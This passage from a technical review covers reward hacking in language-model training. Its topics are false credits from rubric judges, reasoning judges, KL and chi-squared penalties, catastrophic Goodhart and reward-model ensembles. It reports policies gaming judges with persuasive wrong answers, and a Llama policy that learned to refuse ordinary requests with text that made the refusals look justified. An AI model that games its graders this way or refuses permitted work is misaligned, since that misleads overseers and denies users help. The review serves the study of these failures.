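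| The judge treats something implied as stated | The criterion asks why a follow-up scan is needed, and the answer only recommends one | 34.6% |
| The judge matches too loosely | The criterion asks for a specific cause, and the answer discusses the general topic | 29.4% |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both. These proportions also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. The policy was therefore getting more false credits of the same kinds, and there was no sign that it had found one particular way to fool the judge.

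However, this analysis would probably have missed a trick specific to one subject, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave out the subject matter of each mistake. In the most common subtype (32.9% of cases), the criterion had several required parts and the answer lacked one. Splitting such criteria into separate items might prevent many of these mistakes, but the study did not test this.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder kind of false credit. Its baseline policy increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for, and the judge could still score them highly. By step 600, all eight answers received full credit on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the rubric score no longer distinguished complete answers from ones that only claimed to be complete, so training on it did not favor complete answers.

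### A warning sign that needs no stronger judge

Having three frontier models check every criterion is expensive, and a developer training the most capable policy may have no better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that uses only the policy's probabilities.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

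self-internalization gap = average of [log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt and rubric)] per token.

The gap is normally negative, because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. A gap of −0.3 means that each token is on average about 1.35 times as probable with the rubric as without it. If the gap moves toward zero, the policy is learning to write the same way whether or not it sees the rubric.

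This is a useful target because the policy could already write much better answers when it saw the rubric. On medical questions, its gold reward before training was 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. After training with the weak judge, its gold reward without the rubric never rose above about 0.38.

In all four main runs, the gap and the gold reward peaked within 100 steps of each other. The proxy reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge it did not show that the gold reward had already started to fall. The gap and the gold reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, but the timing of the peaks is better evidence because any two measures that rise together for most of a run will correlate strongly. The peaks were also close together for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies.

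The self-internalization gap shows whether the policy is still learning to follow the rubric, so it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept moving toward zero until the end of training, but judges without the rubric preferred the policy's answers from before training.

### When the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the starting policy's medical answers with those of the policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

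| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly listed things to include. Criteria that reward the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or padded. During training, answers became almost three times as long. The share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria that it met fell slightly from 51.6% to 49.6%.

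The longer answers contained more false claims, but this may be because they contained more claims overall. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to have more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was about the same. Someone who wants a thorough answer might accept the extra false claims, but a patient who acts on one of them might not.

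The comparison without the rubric was not neutral either. Its instructions told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the long answers that rubric training encouraged. The study has no human ratings, so it doesn't show which answers patients or doctors would prefer.

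Training on a stronger judge's verdicts instead of the weak judge's still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons against the starting policy. The improvement on HealthBench doesn't establish that overall quality improved, because HealthBench also uses rubrics that give most of their weight to things an answer should include.

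Better rubrics may therefore matter as much as better judges. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests a case where the evidence doesn't support any definite answer, which automatically generated rubrics may handle badly. In one example, an answer that invented a precise probability scored 64 points higher than an honest answer. These scores come from an attacker that set out to exploit the rubric, so they show a flaw that training could reward but not how often a policy would learn to use it.

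### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues (not the group that trained Skywork-Reward-V2) studied whether a judge is harder to hack if it reasons before scoring. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

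They trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges. The policies hacked the reward severely with every judge that scored immediately, whether the judge had 1.7 or 14 billion parameters. The proxy score usually reached its maximum of 9 while the gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally led to a higher peak in the gold score, as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

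With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues found that the policy with the highest scores, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that made the refusals appear justified. They inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy. The gold judge's instructions already warned against answers designed to manipulate it, but the judge continued to reward these answers even when the researchers tried several stronger warnings.

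The same policy also misled GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The policy won 89.6% of comparisons in creative writing, more than Gemini 2.5 did, and 39.1% on difficult general prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, won 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult general prompts, also by manipulating the judge.

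The other two policies did not reach similar scores on the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the starting models. Whether a policy finds such a strategy may therefore depend on its training before being optimized against the judge, as well as on its capability.

The way a judge learned to score mattered more than how well it agreed with the gold judge. In this table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

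| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, immediate score | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14 billion, immediate score, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Rises |

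Liu and colleagues conclude that training a good judge requires access to the gold judge's reasoning. But their finding about the Llama policy suggests another explanation for the rise in gold score. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses, so an answer that misleads one will often mislead the other. A judge trained in another way has different weaknesses, and the gold judge penalizes answers that exploit them. The rise in gold score would then partly measure how similar the trained judge is to the gold judge.

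This might also explain why Raychev and colleagues found the opposite, that Thinking judges produced worse policies than Answer-Only judges. Their gold judge gave immediate verdicts, as their Answer-Only judges did, and their Thinking judges had not learned by imitating its reasoning. In both studies, policies did better on the gold measure when the training judge resembled the gold judge. Neither study tested this explanation, but scoring the same policies with both kinds of gold judge, and with people, would test it.

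Policies scored better when the judge wrote more reasoning. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens led to worse hacking than one that wrote about 200, and policies did best on average with a judge that wrote nearly 1,000. But the gold judge measured these differences, so they don't show that longer reasoning makes a judge resistant to hacking.

### Wrong answers that read well

Tasks with known answers avoid this difficulty because the gold reward doesn't depend on a judge that the policy can mislead. Zhou used such tasks in the experiment described earlier, in which models trained on their own verdicts became more convincing but not more accurate.

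Zhou had the original 4-billion-parameter model grade wrong answers from before and after one round of training, to check that the answers had changed and not just the judge. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, although the number of wrong answers was almost the same. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and well organized, but contained arithmetic errors. The policy had not learned to pad its answers or use unusual formatting, so a filter for those features would have missed these answers.

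Other judges also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training, so these errors were not specific to one model. A Llama judge that played no part in training accepted 48% before and 57% after, and a Gemma judge accepted 76% and 92%. Zhou argues that judges shown a finished answer tend to assess whether it is plausible, and that different models find similar mistakes plausible. Wang also found no sign that policies exploit a weak judge's poor arithmetic. Arithmetic slips made up 10 of 40 sampled errors from training with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 12 of 40 with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 9 of 40 with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

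Rewarding accepted answers caused the effect. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's overstatement of accuracy stayed about the same. The main experiment probably exaggerates the problem, though, because the policy had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

Hacking also depended partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the training with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, three of five runs showed significant hacking and two showed none. In those three runs the answers became longer, whereas the Qwen model's answers had become shorter. Someone who trained only once could therefore miss the problem, and answer length is an unreliable warning sign.

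Selecting among programs, without any training, produced a similar result. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem and chose the one it judged most likely to be correct. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the share that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the share the model accepted and the share that passed grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

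Making a judge commit to its own answer first worked well on arithmetic, but it helped only judges that could solve the problems. On the same set of programs, it reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a similar limit. On a task the judge could not solve, this method made the results worse in both runs, and in one run the selected answers ended up exactly as accurate as the judge's own answer.

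### Predicting which mistake comes first

If policies exploit only some of a judge's mistakes, a developer could save effort by finding out which ones are likely to matter. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict this before training. For each of 14 known kinds of empty or manipulative answer, they calculated what they call its exposure:

exposure = answers sampled per step × share of answers of this kind × share of those that the judge accepts.

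Suppose a policy gives 256 answers per step. If 3% are one kind of wrong answer and the judge accepts 60% of them, the exposure is about 4.6 rewarded answers per step. If 1% are another kind and the judge accepts 90%, the exposure is about 2.3. The policy should exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The kind of answer with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers chose two kinds of answer so that one had higher exposure but the other scored higher on one of exposure's two components. The kind with higher exposure won all six times.

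Exploitation also depended on prompt difficulty, occurring only on prompts that the original policy rarely solved. GRPO reinforces an accepted answer more when the judge rejects more of the other answers in its group. On hard prompts, where the judge initially accepted about a fifth of answers, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as on easy prompts. This is another reason to expect more hacking when developers give policies harder tasks.

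The prediction worked less well once exploitation had begun. In several runs, a kind of answer that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first one. Exposure did not predict this because the researchers measured it only on the starting policy. Fixing only the first weakness may therefore just lead the policy to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning answer and repeated the training in two runs, the policy exploited a different kind, 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs.

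Experiments with deliberately biased judges give similar results. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for adding known biases to rubric judges. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies exploited six of eight such biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. Policies may rarely produce the features that those biases reward, which could explain the delay.

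A developer can calculate exposure only for mistakes they already know about. The 14 kinds in this study were easy for a program to recognize, unlike a plausible but wrong medical claim. The original policy made them in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so Lyu and colleagues added examples to its initial training. In the six runs with only two kinds of answer, these examples made up 3% to 3.8% of that training.

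A policy more capable than this 1.5-billion-parameter one could produce other kinds of mistakes, or the same kinds at different rates, so a developer would have to measure exposure again for each new policy, even with the same judge.

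## Does a KL penalty or early stopping close the gap?

A KL penalty and early stopping can prevent much of the loss from overoptimization, but they don't correct the reward model's mistakes. Both keep the policy close to where it started, which gives less protection when the starting policy already writes persuasive wrong answers.

### What the penalty does

With a KL penalty of weight β, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

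average proxy reward r(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is again the starting policy. In the usual implementation, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the training program estimates the penalty at each token as β times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under π and π₀. The reward model's score arrives only at the end of the answer.

The best policy for this objective is the Bayesian update given earlier,

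π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any one prompt, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it costs nothing when π equals π*.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that under this solution, if two outputs were equally likely at the start, only the proxy reward determines which becomes more likely. If the reward model scores the worse output higher, that output ends up more likely than the better one. A stronger penalty reduces this advantage, as in the earlier example of the invented statistic, but doesn't remove it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the harm from an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

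The penalty weight β also determines how far the policy moves, so choosing β is an indirect way of choosing where to stop. If proxy scores on the starting policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) from the starting policy. For σ = 1, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.5, 2 and 50 nats.

### Experiments with and without a penalty

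Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty weights. The gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, regardless of the penalty weight. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as early stopping would. At the same divergence, penalized runs earned more proxy reward but no measurable extra gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. The team therefore left the penalty out of its other experiments.

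They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

Liu and colleagues got a similar result in their 2026 study of reasoning judges. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers immediately, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the judge to a similar extent at every weight. But even the largest weight may have been weak. Their algorithm divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so σ is about 1, and under the normal approximation a weight of 0.1 allows a KL divergence of 50 nats. A much stronger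 penalty might have prevented the hacking, but it would also have left the policy less room to improve.

A well-chosen penalty can make a large difference compared with training without one. *Correlated Proxies* used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, with five runs per method:

| Method | Median true reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
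| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the comparison did not include unpenalized runs stopped at their peak. The table also shows each penalty at its best weight, which the experimenters found using the true reward. A developer without access to the true reward could easily choose a worse weight.

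Many recent training recipes omit the KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples of models trained this way with rule-based rewards. They explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, but warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a judge. Liu and colleagues also left it out by default because they saw no benefit from it.

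Whether omitting the KL penalty does harm can depend on how training changes the policy without it. If a judge only accepts or rejects answers, every accepted answer earns the same reward, so the ideal penalized policy keeps correct and wrong accepted answers in the same proportions as the starting policy. Without the penalty, training can raise or lower the share of accepted answers that are correct.

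In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a KL penalty made hacking less common than it had been at the start. Raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 removed this benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, unpenalized training ended with nothing but hacking and an accuracy of zero. In such settings, a penalty helps only if the starting policy's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that unpenalized training would reach.

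### Why a strong starting policy weakens the protection

Suppose that a share q of a policy's answers to a prompt are persuasive wrong answers that the reward model scores highly. If training makes the policy write only those answers, in their original proportions, each becomes 1/q times as likely, and the KL divergence is log(1/q). Hacking only some of the time costs less. This table is an illustration with invented starting shares, not a measurement:

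| Persuasive wrong answers at the start | Cost of writing only these | Cost of writing them half the time | Cost of writing them a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 6.2 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 2.8 nats | 0.4 nats |
| 1 in 20 | 3.0 nats | 0.8 nats | 0.02 nats |

The more often a policy already writes persuasive wrong answers, the less KL divergence it needs to write nothing else. A limit of 4 nats would prevent that change if one in a thousand of the policy's answers were persuasive but wrong at the start, but not if one in twenty were.

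A more capable policy may make fewer mistakes overall, so the danger is greatest on problems it usually fails. Suppose, again with invented accuracies, that a weaker and a stronger policy each solve a hard problem in 20% of attempts, and that the judge accepts every correct answer. For the wrong answers, take the acceptance rates implied by Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiment, 32% for the weaker policy and 83% for the stronger one. If each policy learns to write only answers that the judge accepts, without changing their proportions, the results are as follows:

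| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted at the start | 46% | 86% |
| KL divergence after training | 0.79 nats | 0.15 nats |
| Accuracy after training | 44% | 23% |

Both policies earn the maximum reward after training. The stronger one has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from its initial policy and has gained three percentage points in accuracy. A tighter KL limit would not make it more accurate, because the wrong answers that the judge rewards were already common before training.

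A strong policy can also improve with little KL divergence from its starting point. If it solves a problem in half its attempts, shifting to only correct answers takes a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence measures how much the distribution has changed, and a change of the same size can make the answers better or worse.

### Very large errors

The penalty can also fail when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0.

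"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the starting policy is as close to zero as you like. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, that policy's average quality is essentially no better than the starting policy's. This outcome is the catastrophic Goodhart of the title.

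The policy in the proof puts a little probability on answers with extreme scores. For example, giving 1% of the probability to answers that score above 1,000 raises the average score by about 10 or more. So does giving 0.001% to answers that score above a million. How much divergence this takes depends on how rare such answers were. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e^(−t):

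| Score exceeded | New probability | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

More extreme answers give the same gain with almost no KL divergence when the tail is heavy, but the divergence stays near 10 nats when the tail is light.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that reinforcement learning will find it. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during ordinary penalized training. But a fixed limit on divergence might not help. They suggest that a policy that has reached the limit could still raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, giving up quality elsewhere to stay within the limit.

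Real reward models don't appear to meet the condition. Kwa and colleagues tested two models on random text, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and also tested the larger one on 16,000 answers from a language model. The rewards looked light-tailed, although the larger model's results on random text were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for text with unusually high reward. Using the best result 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search all possible text, so a more powerful search might still find extreme rewards.

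In Kwa and colleagues' model, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Yet Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in practice depend on quality. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Answers of middling quality receive random errors with a variance of 4, while very good and very bad answers receive none. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to middling answers with large errors.

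Capping the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but not ordinary hacking. Liu and colleagues' policies, for example, hacked judges whose maximum score was 9.

### Heavier penalties on unusual answers

*Correlated Proxies* recommends replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers drawn from π, of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1.

When training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, that answer contributes log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the average in the KL formula and 999 to the average in the chi-squared formula. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages concentrating on originally very rare answers more strongly than the KL penalty does.

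The paper also proves a lower bound on the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's answers, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward on those answers. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ)·(gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

If the correlation ρ is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.5 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees an improvement. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. In the theory, the penalty's weight is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.31 for a correlation of 0.95 and 0.6 for 0.8.

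The bound uses the correlation on the starting policy's answers. This correlation can be lower for a stronger policy, so a developer would need to measure it again before reusing the penalty. Penalizing chi-squared divergence also can't prevent the policy from using mistakes that were common at the start. If the policy writes only answers that made up a third of the starting policy's output, the chi-squared divergence is just 2.

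In these results, chi-squared divergence did only slightly better than KL for language models. Its 0.13-point advantage in the table above is smaller than the standard deviation among the KL runs, although the chi-squared runs varied less.

Over many steps, small changes in an agent's actions can eventually lead to very different situations, so *Correlated Proxies* also penalized differences in the situations the policy reached. This change mattered more for such agents. In the paper's version of the insulin simulation, the proxy favored cheaper treatment and the true reward measured health. Penalizing changes in actions brought no improvement over the starting policy, while penalizing changes in the situations reached clearly improved patients' health. The two penalties are equivalent when a language model writes a single answer, but could differ when it uses tools or holds a long conversation.

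Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the safety of best-of-n depends on how well the starting policy covers good answers. Their coverage coefficient, C, is small when good answers are already common. If a comparison policy writes only the good answers, and these make up a share p of the starting policy's output, then C = 1/p.

Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's answers. It has been proved that when C is at least 16, no method can guarantee that its average true reward will fall short of the comparison policy's by less than ε√C/4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker starting policy has C = 25 and the reward model's ε on its answers is 0.1. The limit is then 0.125. A stronger policy might have C = 16, but if its unfamiliar answers raise ε to 0.2, the limit rises to 0.2. Better coverage (a lower C)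 can therefore fail to compensate for a less accurate reward model.

For best-of-n, they bound the shortfall from the comparison policy by roughly

C/n + ε√n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. More samples are more likely to include a good answer, but they also give the reward model more chances to choose a bad one. With C = 25, this expression is lowest at about 290 samples when ε is 0.01, and at about 100 when ε is 0.05. A developer rarely knows either quantity for a particular prompt, so the best n may be impossible to determine in practice.

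Their alternative applies a principle from reinforcement learning called pessimism, which means distrusting high estimates where the evidence is weak. It samples answers from a distribution proportional to

π₀(y|x)·max{0, r(x, y) − λ},

where λ depends on the prompt and the weight of the penalty. This is the ideal policy under a chi-squared penalty. An answer's probability rises in proportion to its score above λ, instead of exponentially as under a KL penalty, so one very high score has less influence. For any fixed weight, the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as n increases. But the best weight again depends on C and ε.

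Huang and colleagues tested this with the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, using 8,192 samples:

| Reward model | Change in accuracy with best-of-n | Change with pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the smaller reward model but produced little gain, and it had no clear effect with the larger one. Many of the differences on other tasks were also too small to be statistically reliable. As in *Correlated Proxies*, the table shows results at the best penalty weight, so it doesn't show how well a developer would do without correct answers for tuning that weight.

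### Choosing when to stop without gold labels

Early stopping can do no better than the highest gold reward reached during the run. In Wang's runs where accuracy never rose, the best policy was the one training started from. When gold reward does peak, the peak usually can't be detected from the proxy reward.

A developer could run a small experiment with gold labels, find the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks, and use it as a limit in later runs. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at almost the same divergence, which partly supports this. The limit could also grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues recommend. But a limit from a weaker policy may be too loose for a policy whose mistakes are more persuasive from the start, and divergences from one training algorithm don't apply to another.

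Some warning signs can come from the training run itself. For example, the self-internalization gap can show when a policy trained on rubrics stops learning to follow them. Ackermann and colleagues studied the gradient norm, which measures how sharply the expected reward changes with the policy's weights. They argue that hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy reward, such as a particular format that makes a judge accept a wrong answer.

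In one run, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer. The gradient norm rose as reward hacking began and the true reward collapsed. A developer could stop training when the norm starts to rise, without needing gold labels.

The researchers instead used the norm during training, by subtracting a penalty for large gradients from the reward. This favors policies whose reward stays similar when their weights change slightly. They report that it worked better than a KL penalty, whether the reward came from a reward model, rules or a judge. They also had some success with periodically resetting the reference policy, so that the KL penalty is measured from a newer version of the policy instead of the original.

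Their theory assumes outputs that vary continuously, which text does not. It also doesn't rule out mistakes that cover a broad range of similar answers. Zhou's policy learned to write tidy wrong solutions that several different judges accepted. If small changes to such solutions leave their scores high, the gradient norm might not reveal the problem.

The most direct check is to label a sample of answers at several points during training. If about half the answers are correct, detecting a five-percentage-point fall in accuracy with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes roughly 1,600 labelled answers at each of two checkpoints. Comparing answers to the same prompts can reduce that number, but the labels must come from people or tools that can recognize the policy's mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators' approval rose while correctness barely changed, so a developer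 relying on their judgments would have seen no reason to stop training.

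## Do ensembles or retrained reward models close the gap?

Ensembles and retrained reward models both narrow the proxy–gold gap, and have done so when the policy had more parameters than its reward model. Neither reliably removes errors that come from the labels, because an ensemble can detect a mistake only if its members disagree about it, and new labels can correct one only if the labeller notices it.

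### How an ensemble scores an answer

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. There are three common ways to combine their scores R₁, …, R_k:

- average: the mean of the scores
- worst case: the lowest score
- variance penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean

In this example the scores are invented and λ is 0.5:

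| Answer | Three scores | Average | Worst case | With variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Bad, and one model overrates it | 3.0, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Bad, and all three overrate it | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The scores in the second row have a variance of (1.7² + 0.7² + 1.0²)/3 = 1.46, so the penalty is 0.73. The average ranks this bad answer above the good one, while the worst case and the variance penalty rank it below. The variance penalty puts the good answer first only if λ exceeds about 0.21. No method ranks the bad answer in the last row below the good one.

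Using the lowest score in the ensemble can also penalize a strong policy for a good but unusual answer, because only one reward model has to score that answer too low.

The scores also need a common scale, because each reward model in the ensemble can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. These constants don't affect how the average score ranks answers to that prompt, but they make the lowest score across models meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

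### Ensembles with simulated labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The policy was about 200 times the size of the smallest reward model and slightly larger than the largest. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, and in most experiments the researchers reversed 25% of its labels to simulate disagreement among human annotators.

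Each ensemble had five members. They started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, but differed in the random initial weights of the output layer and in the order of the data.

With best-of-n sampling, up to 12,500 samples per prompt, neither the worst case nor the variance penalty led to any overoptimization. The average did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. With the 44-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. That percentage depends on where the gold scale has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the gold model preferred an answer from the ensemble's policy to one from a single reward model's policy, with noisy labels throughout:

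| Reward model size | Best-of-n, average | Best-of-n, variance penalty | Reinforcement learning, average | Reinforcement learning, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The variance penalty helped at every reward model size, including when the policy was far larger than the reward models. This is evidence that ensembles can work despite a large difference in parameter count. It doesn't show how their benefit changes as a policy becomes more capable, because the experiment used only one policy.

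In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's worst-case score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and that larger penalty also held back the policy's improvement. With the small KL penalty, the ensembles' gold scores remained stable even when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

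Disagreement among the ensemble members helps explain the difference between the methods. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning on their average score, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of 0.1. A policy that optimizes the average can keep exploiting whichever member overrates its answers, and the variance penalty reduces the reward for doing so.

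### Why different pretraining helps

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether reward models that share pretraining also share mistakes. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, using human comparisons instead of simulated ones.

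Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, but their scores differed much more on the answers that optimization selected. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and its top-scoring summary received 2.88 on average. Reward models from the same pretraining gave that summary 2.63, and those from different pretraining gave it 2.35. Models with the same pretraining therefore shared just over half of the first model's excess over the models with different pretraining.

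An ensemble of reward models with different pretraining also selected better summaries. A larger reward model rated this ensemble's selections above the starting policy's summaries 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The reinforcement-learning results include reward models smaller than, equal to and larger than the policy. The summarization policy had 770 million parameters. This table shows its gold score after training with a KL penalty weight of 0.03 and then, in a separate run, with a weaker penalty of 0.01. Both ensembles used the average:

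| Reward model size | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

When the reward models were smaller than the policy, weakening the penalty lowered the gold score even for the ensemble with different pretraining. When they were the same size as the policy, only that ensemble continued to improve. When they were larger, all three improved.

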